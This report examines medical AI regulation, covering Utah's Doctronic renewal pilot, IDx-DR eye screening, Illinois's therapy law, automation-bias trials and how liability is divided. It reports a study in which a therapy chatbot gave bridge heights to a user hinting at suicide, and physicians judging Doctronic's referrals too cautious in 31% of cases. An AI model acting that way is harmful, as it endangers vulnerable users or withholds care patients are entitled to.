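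### What the results show

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case on for clinical reasons, physicians thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

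Doctronic's 97% figure is generous because it includes renewals that the first physician would not have accepted but a second would have. Out of 100 renewals that the AI recommended, the first physician would have accepted 91, the second would have accepted about six of the other nine, and both would have had doubts about the last three. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information that the AI had gathered. If that information left out a bad kidney test result, the physician may not have known about it either, and would then have agreed with the AI's mistake.

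Nonalgorithmic cites later figures, for January to September, from an investigation by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals under review, two physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If physicians had reviewed all of the roughly 600, the rate of disagreement would be about 2%, close to the 3% in the early data.

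Doctronic also reports no adverse events, but with so few renewals this is weak evidence. When an event has not yet occurred, the usual upper estimate of its rate is three divided by the number of cases. So even if 600 patients had come to no harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 200. Physicians were also checking orders before they went out, which partly explains the absence of harm. A team of ten volunteer clinicians has begun checking the company's data for the state.

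In July the company said it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but in August the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement's first twelve months ended in late October. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open in November, so the state has probably granted the one extension the agreement allows.

Utah has expanded its programme without waiting for the results. In October it authorised an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). Other new pilots include one in physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). In its slides, the state asks the licensing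 board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

### A narrower machine with better evidence

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, a retinal screening system, in 2018. The system determines whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. It does not look for glaucoma or other eye diseases. The FDA excluded people with existing retinopathy or symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, who need to see an eye specialist anyway.

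A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. The software first checks whether the photographs are good enough to grade, and gives no result if they are too dark, blurred or badly framed. The staff member then tries again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A patient whose eyes still can't be photographed well needs an ordinary eye examination.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, published the main trial with colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where the staff who photographed the patients' eyes had never done so before. Specialist graders at an outside reading centre determined the correct answers from more detailed images. The software identified 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both results exceeded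 the targets the researchers had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. The software could grade 96.1% of the patients.

The system misses about one case in eight. This is easier to accept in a screening test than it sounds, because retinopathy usually develops slowly and a patient with a negative result should return in a year. Some patients won't return, and their disease may never be detected.

The two systems differ most in which problems with their information they can detect. IDx-DR receives the photograph itself, which is also the main evidence that a human grader would use, so its developer could build a check for blur. Doctronic's software can detect a label that doesn't match or an answer that conflicts with another, but it can't determine from a missing blood test whether the result would have been normal or alarming. The remedy is to require the result before renewal, as the state proposed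 for blood thinners, so that the software can check whether it is missing.

Abràmoff's company, now Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for IDx-DR's diagnoses when a clinic uses the software as directed, and carries malpractice insurance to cover it. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should do the same. Accepting liability is easier for IDx-DR than for most medical AI because the company knows the software's error rates and each output is one of two statements that an expert can check against a photograph. The clinic is still responsible for photographing the right patient and arranging the referral.

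### Matching responsibility to the size of the AI's role

A staging scheme published in *Nature* in July 2026 ties responsibility to the size of the AI's role in care. On that principle, the word "autonomous" is too broad, because a system can fully control a very small decision or play a minor part in a large one.

IDx-DR grades the photographs without a clinician reading them, so its developer should be accountable for the grade. This decision is small, and an eye specialist makes every decision about treatment. IDx-DR's role has not changed since the FDA authorised it for this use.

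In phase one, Doctronic's AI recommends and a physician decides, so much of the responsibility for a bad renewal belongs to that physician, and the company answers for the quality of the information it supplied. In phase two, the renewal takes effect before anyone reads it. A physician who finds a mistake a week later can stop the next refill but may be too late to prevent harm from the first. By phase three, nine out of ten renewals will get no physician review unless someone asks for one, and the company should answer for almost all of them.

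Utah's agreement makes only half of this adjustment. It relieves the named prescriber of professional discipline, which is fair to a doctor who never saw the case. But someone else must then take responsibility, and Doctronic's terms of service tried to disclaim it. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, sees the company's insurance as a sign that technology companies may begin to share liability for semi-autonomous systems. Shared liability will benefit patients more if the state requires the company to remove its disclaimers before entering phase two.

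### Laws that reserve therapy to people

Other states have barred software from providing some kinds of care. Illinois did this for psychotherapy in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Under the act, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. AI may not make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. A therapist who uses AI to draft a treatment plan must review and approve the plan. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if the software works from a recording of the session. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation. The act does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help materials.

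Nevada passed a similar law in 2025. Utah instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limits what their suppliers may do with users' data.

The first argument for a ban is that some therapy clients are suicidal, delusional or very young, and would struggle to notice wrong advice. A therapist can lose their licence and must act when a client is in danger, whereas a company selling a chatbot may disclaim any such relationship, much as Doctronic's terms did. Mistakes are also hard to find in therapy, because there is no agreed answer to what a therapist should have said at a given point in a session, whereas an eye specialist can grade a photograph again. A client who gets worse may also stop logging in.

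A 2025 study led by researchers at Stanford University also provides direct evidence of danger. A tester told therapy chatbots about losing a job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. One chatbot expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge. Newer models may handle that question better, but a list of forbidden words would miss this kind of failure.

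Opponents of these laws can point out that for people without a therapist, the alternative to software may be a long wait or no help. In a trial published by Dartmouth College researchers in 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, a much larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations so they could step in, but it does show that a carefully built program can help some people more than waiting does.

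The Illinois act makes no allowance for such evidence, so a clinic could not offer a program like Therabot even if trials had shown that it worked and a therapist read every conversation. The act may also push people who can't get a supervised therapy program towards a worse option, confiding in a general-purpose chatbot that isn't sold as therapy and that no clinician monitors.

The accountability argument therefore supports a narrower law than the one Illinois passed. It justifies stopping companies from selling unsupervised therapy to people in crisis while disclaiming responsibility for the result, but not banning a tested program for mild depression when a named clinician chooses who may use it, monitors the conversations and answers for any harm. A state that wanted to allow such supervised programs but still prohibit those unsupervised sales could borrow Utah's phases, provided it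 also required trial results before the first patient used a program and let the licensing board see the results.

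## How much a practitioner's review catches

Both the Utah pilot and the Illinois therapy law rely on a practitioner's review, which protects patients only if practitioners notice when the software is wrong. Several recent trials have measured how often they do.

### What the rules expect of the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act describes the human check in most detail in Article 14, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current wording, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires a developer to supply such a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely. The developer must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

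Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who studied this clause, argue that the Act focuses on developers and neglects how the design of tools and the conditions in which people use them cause the bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself.

Article 14 does not bind medical AI yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices belong to the second group because an outside body has to assess them before sale. Annex III includes emergency triage, so the earlier date could apply to the tool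 in the chest-pain case.

The rules may change again before then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework for these products and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. The European Parliament is due to vote on the device reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

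In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Under a law of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
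- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The 2022 version favoured software that offers a list of options. Under the revision, the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still fits the fourth condition poorly, because the clinician has no time to review the recommendation.

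The American rule depends more heavily on the reviewer than the European rule does. In Europe, human oversight adds a safeguard to a product that an outside body has usually assessed. In the United States, the possibility of review can be the reason no regulator assesses the product.

### When the advice is wrong

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians trained in AI would still follow its bad advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the software behind chatbots) can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers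 had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in some cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group named the right diagnosis despite wrong advice in about 62% of the flawed cases.

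Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the errors probably did more harm among those who read them than the overall result shows. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of three correct answers rather than the influence of three wrong ones.

In the 2023 study *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Their review therefore did not catch enough of the biased model's errors to keep them as accurate as they were without AI.

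Experience helps practitioners catch an AI's errors, but even very experienced ones miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes another experiment from 2023, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

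People sometimes accept recommendations they doubt. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, so they had better grounds for disagreeing.

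Some evidence from real work is also reassuring. In child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania, staff were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial planted no dangerous errors, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

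### Whether explanations help

The FDA's fourth condition assumes that a clinician who can see the reasons for a recommendation can judge it. How well they can do so depends on the kind of reason. If software recommends a dose and cites a guideline and a kidney test, a doctor can look up both. A heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the software, is much harder to check. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, adding heat maps to the biased model's advice reduced the loss of accuracy only from 11.3 points to 9.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

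Written explanations have produced better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were too small to distinguish from chance.

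Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of suggested diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time without it, so the reasoning did not help them catch more errors than the diagnosis alone. With the list, they followed the wrong top suggestion in 80.0% of such cases.

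Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason in steps, and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the output was correct, but it disappeared when they compared only the cases in which all three forms of output were right or all three were wrong.

The result for the list is more surprising, because a list appears to leave the choice to the doctor. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for a sixth option because the five listed seem complete. The percentages come from only a few wrong answers, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the finding somewhat supports the FDA's decision to stop treating a single recommendation as a problem in itself.

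A language model generates its "reasoning" as text, and that text may not match the process that produced the answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that because the text resembles an expert thinking aloud, readers may credit the software with understanding and defer to it. They cite research in which people trusted an output more because it came with an explanation, even when the explanation was random. They want developers to stop presenting such reasoning to users as an explanation.

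Their argument is strong against treating the software's explanation as a record of how it works, but weaker against using the explanation as a list of claims to check. If the software explains that a scan shows a mass behind the right eye, a radiologist can look for the mass, whether or not that observation led the model to its diagnosis. The explanation is much less useful to someone who can't verify it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an output the harder it is to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

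### Telling doctors who is responsible

If practitioners follow bad advice because they feel less responsible for the result, a clear statement of responsibility might make them more careful. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), an online experiment with licensed hospital physicians in China. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group.

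Every physician diagnosed ten vignettes, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each one, the physician first gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating. GPT-5.2 then gave its own diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their answer before submitting it.

The control group received no intervention. The second group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and the third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. The fourth group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", saw a reminder about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

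| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full physician responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Making physicians fully responsible had almost no effect on accuracy. The reminder group got about 7.2 of ten cases right, compared with 5.9 in the control group, and its confidence matched its results much more closely. The equal-sharing group had the lowest accuracy, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance (P = .07). The evidence that this group was poorly calibrated is stronger. Its physicians were right about half the time but, judging by the calibration gap of 0.383, felt almost 90% sure.

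The trial's main weakness is its size. With 24 physicians in each group, the true gain from the reminder could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 percentage points. The result holds after a strict correction for the six comparisons that Liu and Wu made between groups. They entered the trial in a clinical trials registry only afterwards. This is a minor problem because they had filed the outcomes and planned analysis on another platform before collecting data, which makes it less likely that they picked their best result.

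The use of a simulation is a more serious limitation. No patient could be harmed and no physician could face a claim, so the experiment tested the effect of a sentence about responsibility, not the real prospect of a lawsuit. Liu and Wu acknowledge that a reminder may also work well for ten cases and then be routinely dismissed.

It is also unclear whether the reminder reduced automation bias or its opposite, because we don't know which changed answers were improvements. The researchers planted no errors and do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. A model of its generation would probably answer most licensing questions correctly. If so, the control group's main failing was rejecting good advice, and the reminder may have helped physicians accept it. But the equal-sharing group also changed its answers more often than the control group and ended up no more accurate.

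The trial casts doubt on the common assumption that giving clinicians all the responsibility makes them a better check. It also suggests a cheap change that a hospital could test on real work, asking for a second look at the moment of disagreement instead of relying on a policy that staff read once.

### Time, volume and rare errors

Practitioners in these trials worked in unusually good conditions. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, whereas the nurse in the chest-pain example accepted the rating after about a minute. Suppose a doctor has two hours to sign off 80 AI-drafted reports, and a proper check of each takes five minutes. The doctor can check 24 properly or spend 90 seconds on each of the 80. If the doctor signs all 80, each signature may still count as a review in the hospital's records and in law.

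Errors are also much rarer in practice than in most trials. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half their cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in almost a third of the later mammograms. People find rare things harder to spot. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct drafts in a row is therefore worse placed to notice the next mistake than a trial participant, even though fewer patients receive wrong advice to begin with.

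Practitioners also find it difficult to learn a tool's weaknesses from experience. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment or not. Physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the results. Both groups responded equally, but the physicians still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. Triage nurses would find this even harder because they seldom see the results.

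### Loss of skill

To overrule software, a practitioner needs knowledge that does not come from it. The best-known evidence that AI may erode such knowledge comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

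The doctors may have become less practised at searching, or may have come to expect the highlighting. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload over the same months could also explain the result. It also measured detection without AI, which is a different skill from noticing that an AI has missed something, though the two are related because a doctor who searches less carefully will catch fewer of the software's omissions.

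Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes the worry that junior doctors who use models as "answer engines" will get less practice in listing possible diagnoses, ranking the dangerous ones and changing their minds. The evidence for lasting harm is still thin, and much of it is surveys and opinion. If the worry is justified, the harm will appear slowly, as doctors who learned to diagnose without AI retire and the reviewing passes to those who never did.

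### Making review more than a signature

Asking practitioners for their own judgement before showing them the AI's helps protect their independence, and it creates a record that makes later changes visible. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Practitioners could reasonably give their judgement first where the tool is known to make dangerous errors, and see the advice first where the greater danger is overlooking a rare disease.

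A specific warning may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the team behind the Pakistani trial, tested one with 72 AI-trained physicians and, again, errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Ratings from three language models of different families determined the light's colour. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The lights direct physicians' limited attention to the doubtful cases, but a green light could make an error harder to catch if all three models miss it.

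Reviewers also need to check the images given to the tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and received advice from an AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. Someone who later sees only the saved image and the AI's result would be unlikely to discover that the image was taken at the wrong angle.

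The same review recommends that clinics record the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision. An invented audit of 400 cases shows what this could reveal:

| First opinions | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 290 | 290 | 0 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

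The clinicians alone would have been right 320 times, and the AI alone 350 times. Clinicians using the AI were also right 350 times, because they corrected 18 of its 50 errors but wrongly rejected 18 of its correct answers. Their review therefore did not improve on the AI's accuracy, although the rise from 320 to 350 could be mistaken for a success of human review. A count of signatures would show only that 400 reviews were completed, and a count of overrides would not distinguish the useful ones from the harmful ones.

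The hospital should look first at the 12 cases in which a clinician abandoned a correct answer. If most happened on night shifts, more staff might help. If most of the patients were women, staff need to know that the tool performs worse for women, and the developer needs to fix it. In the 20 cases where both the clinician and the tool were wrong, asking the clinician to try harder would probably achieve little, and a further test or a second specialist would be more useful.

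Such an audit has to wait until someone knows the right answers, which may take months. A hospital can get quicker results by giving staff practice cases with planted errors, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to test screeners. It would have to keep these cases out of real patients' records and use the results to set safe workloads. If staff catch most planted errors at ten cases an hour and few at forty, the hospital knows roughly how many cases it can ask them to sign off in an hour before they start missing most errors.

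## How the law divides liability among practitioner, care organisation and developer

A hospital that measures how many planted errors its staff catch also creates evidence that could be used in a lawsuit. If the results show that reviewers miss most errors at forty cases an hour, and managers keep assigning that many, an injured patient's lawyer will want to see those results. How much they help the patient's case depends on whom the patient sues and on what legal ground. The main options are a negligence claim against the practitioner or the care organisation, and a negligence or product liability claim against the developer.

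### A claim against the practitioner

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is easy to establish for the woman with chest pain, because a triage nurse owes a duty of care to every patient at the desk.

Breach is harder, and the English test for it comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee, a 1957 case about a man who was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy without a relaxant drug. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants, and the hospital won. Under Bolam, practitioners are not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts what they did. Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority made clear in 1997 that this opinion must have a logical basis. If experienced triage nurses testified that they too would have accepted "not urgent", the nurse would have a good defence, unless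 the court found it illogical to leave a pale, sweating patient waiting because of a score that took account of neither sign.

To prove causation, the woman must show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have saved the heart muscle. English courts would award her full compensation if the chance was 60% and none if it was 40%, a rule the House of Lords upheld in Gregg v Scott in 2005. Many American states would compensate her for the lost chance. Damage means the injury and its costs, such as lost earnings. A patient who waited three hours in fear but came to no harm would have no claim.

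These elements are the same with or without AI. The software's advice mainly affects the evidence on breach and causation:

| AI advice | Practitioner's response | Breach | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Followed | Usually no claim, because the patient got the right care. | Does not arise. |
| Right | Rejected | The practitioner needs a reason that responsible colleagues would accept. | Often easier to prove, because the record contains advice that would have avoided the harm. |
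| Wrong | Followed | Depends on whether a reasonable practitioner would have noticed the error or checked further. | The patient must show that a proper check would have changed the treatment in time. |
| Wrong | Rejected | Usually no claim, because the patient escaped the error. | Does not arise. |

If harm follows, the court judges the decision by what the practitioner could have known at the time, so a nurse who follows wrong advice may have acted reasonably. A doctor who rejects wrong advice for a foolish reason is not liable, because by luck the decision caused no harm.

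Rejecting good advice will become riskier as tools improve. However, Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a program's better average record doesn't oblige a doctor to defer to it. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor on a particular patient. In Berz's view, a doctor has a duty to use a tool only when a regulator has approved it, a body such as NICE (which assesses treatments for the English health service) has endorsed it, and doctors can find out what it is for and where it fails. A doctor who then declines to use it needs a specific reason, such as a patient unlike those it was built for, rather than vague unease.

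Berz adds that a doctor can have a duty to follow a particular output only if the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the tool produced it. This condition is doubtful. Berz suggests heat maps as one aid, but they did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Good trials can also make up for a missing explanation, as they do for lithium. If trials showed that a tool's unexplained warnings found many heart attacks, a court could reasonably expect a doctor to respond to one by at least ordering a heart tracing.

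A doctor who follows wrong advice from an endorsed tool starts with a good defence, according to Berz. The defence weakens if the doctor used the tool outside its intended purpose, or if the patient's history or other tests contradicted the advice. When the possible harm is grave, the doctor may need to investigate further if the tool shows no reason for its output. Berz also argues that if doctors know a tool works less well for a particular group, a patient in that group may have a right to be told before consenting. That right might not apply if the tool simply hasn't been tested on the group. The chest-pain nurse knew of no such weakness and so had nothing to disclose, but the hospital had received reports of two missed cases in women.

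American courts also compare doctors with their competent peers, although the details vary by state. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in *JAMA* that this gives doctors a reason to follow AI only when it recommends what they would have done anyway. This lowers their legal risk but wastes the tool in cases where it could help. The incentive should weaken as AI use becomes normal.

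### A claim against the care organisation

A patient who sues over hospital care in England normally sues the NHS trust that employs the staff, and a state-run scheme pays any damages. An individual nurse is unlikely to pay personally, though the nurse's employer or regulator may still take action. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors with their own insurance, so the hospital is not automatically liable for their mistakes.

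Vicarious liability also requires that an employee did something wrong. If the chest-pain nurse acted reasonably in the minute available, the hospital is not vicariously liable, and the woman has to prove that the hospital itself was negligent. The UK Supreme Court's 2018 decision in Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust would help her show that it owed her a duty of care. A receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within thirty minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The court held that the trust owed him a duty not to give misleading information about waiting times, whether a clinician or a receptionist gave it. A patient could argue that the same duty applies when software puts her in the wrong queue.

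To show breach, she could point to the hospital's failure to test the tool on its own patients, to warn the nurses or to act on the two earlier misses. Courts weigh the risk and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it. If a heart tracing cost £20, giving one to each of the 765 people whom the tool rated "not urgent" would cost £15,300. If the tracings revealed three of the five missed heart attacks, and each delay would have caused £50,000 of harm, the hospital would have prevented £150,000 of harm for about a tenth of that sum. English courts don't treat this comparison as a formula, but a hospital would struggle to argue that the precaution was unreasonable.

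Each failing must also have made a difference. Better training would not have helped a nurse who had no time to use it, and the hospital could argue this if a claimant relied only on poor training. The missing second nurse and the ignored reports are stronger grounds, because having a second nurse or acting on the reports could have led to an earlier tracing.

### A claim against the developer

The developer may be liable in negligence or for a defective product. A wrong output does not by itself prove a defect, because a tool that catches 90% of heart attacks will miss some even when it works as designed. The patient has to show that the tool was less safe than the law requires. In many American states, she is also expected to show that a reasonable safer design existed. She might propose a lower threshold for women, and the developer would reply that more false alarms would lengthen the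 urgent queue and harm other patients.

The difference between the sexes would be her best evidence, but it rests on small numbers. The tool missed 4 of 20 heart attacks in women and 1 of 30 in men. If it were equally good at detecting heart attacks in both sexes and missed five of the 50 at random, at least four of the five would be in women about one time in 13. The developer could argue that it had found only a possible weakness. This argument would help it more against a claim that the design was defective than against a claim that the developer should have disclosed the figures.

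American failure-to-warn claims usually face the learned intermediary rule, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs and devices. Under this rule, a manufacturer meets its duty by adequately warning the practitioner, who is then responsible for advising the patient. If the warning was inadequate, the patient generally has to show that a better one would have changed what the practitioner did. In the chest-pain case, the developer might argue that a hospital that ignored two reports from its own staff would also have ignored a warning from the manufacturer.

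The rule assumes that a professional receives the warning and has a real chance to act on it. But a hospital's purchasing department may receive the manual while the triage nurse sees only a coloured label. With an autonomous system such as IDx-DR, no clinician interprets the images, so there is little reason to treat warning a clinician as enough.

Some American developers can also argue that federal authorisation blocks claims under state law. Medical Economics (2025) cites Dickson v. Dexcom, a 2024 Louisiana case about whether authorisation through De Novo, the FDA's route for new kinds of device, has this effect. The product was not AI, but IDx-DR reached the market by the same route. If courts widely accept the defence, patients could lose their claims against developers and be left to sue hospitals and practitioners. Developers whose software falls outside the FDA's device rules would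 have no authorisation to rely on, so avoiding regulation might increase their legal risk.

### Why opacity makes these claims hard to prove

When a person fails to recognise a patient's heart attack, a lawyer can ask what that person saw and thought. A triage program may record only a score. Rerunning the case may not reproduce the error, because the developer may have updated the program since, and a program that generates text can answer the same question differently the next time. The patient then has to rely on statistics, which describe groups rather than individual cases.

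Suppose the tool misses 20 of every 100 heart attacks in women, and nurses working without it would miss 8. Nurses would then have caught at least 12 of the 20 heart attacks the tool missed. Since 12 is more than half of 20, a woman in that group can say that her miss was probably avoidable. If nurses would miss 12, they are only certain to have caught 8 of the 20, and the statistics alone no longer prove her case. Lawyers call this test "doubling of the risk", because the tool has to miss more than twice as many as the alternative. Berz notes that English courts have considered it but remain reluctant to decide individual cases on group figures.

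A claimant can sometimes ask the court to infer negligence from the accident itself. Berz argues that this rarely suits AI, because tools make errors even when everyone has taken care and because control is divided among several parties. Missing records give the claimant a stronger argument. In Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise at work as the law required, so the Court of Appeal looked more favourably on the evidence of the worker who said the noise had damaged his hearing. But in Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan (2012), the judge refused to draw an inference in the claimant's favour from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

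The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, once its postponed duties apply. Patients may start medical claims years after treatment, so a hospital that wants to defend itself, or to recover money from a developer, should keep the inputs, the software version, the output and the practitioner's response for much longer.

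### What licences and indemnities do

In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court decided Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems, a wrongful-death case involving a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

A licence is a contract between a developer and its customer, so it does not take away the rights of a patient who never signed it. A clause in which the clinic agrees to interpret the results is better understood as evidence of what the developer agreed to do, and it makes it harder to say that the developer took on the patient's diagnosis. This reasoning suits a tool that produces measurements for a doctor to study, but it is poorly suited to a triage tool in a hospital that allows a minute for each patient, because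 the contract then makes staff responsible for a decision they have no time to make. The ruling is binding only in Alabama, but any developer can copy the clause.

An indemnity moves the cost after a court has decided who is liable. Suppose an English court awards a patient £1 million and finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. The patient can normally collect the full sum from either, and the one who pays can recover the other's share. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital bears the whole £1 million. If instead the developer had capped its liability to the hospital at a year's licence fee of £50,000, and the cap covered such recoveries, the hospital could bear £950,000. The patient receives the same amount under either contract, but the developer has much less reason to fix the tool.

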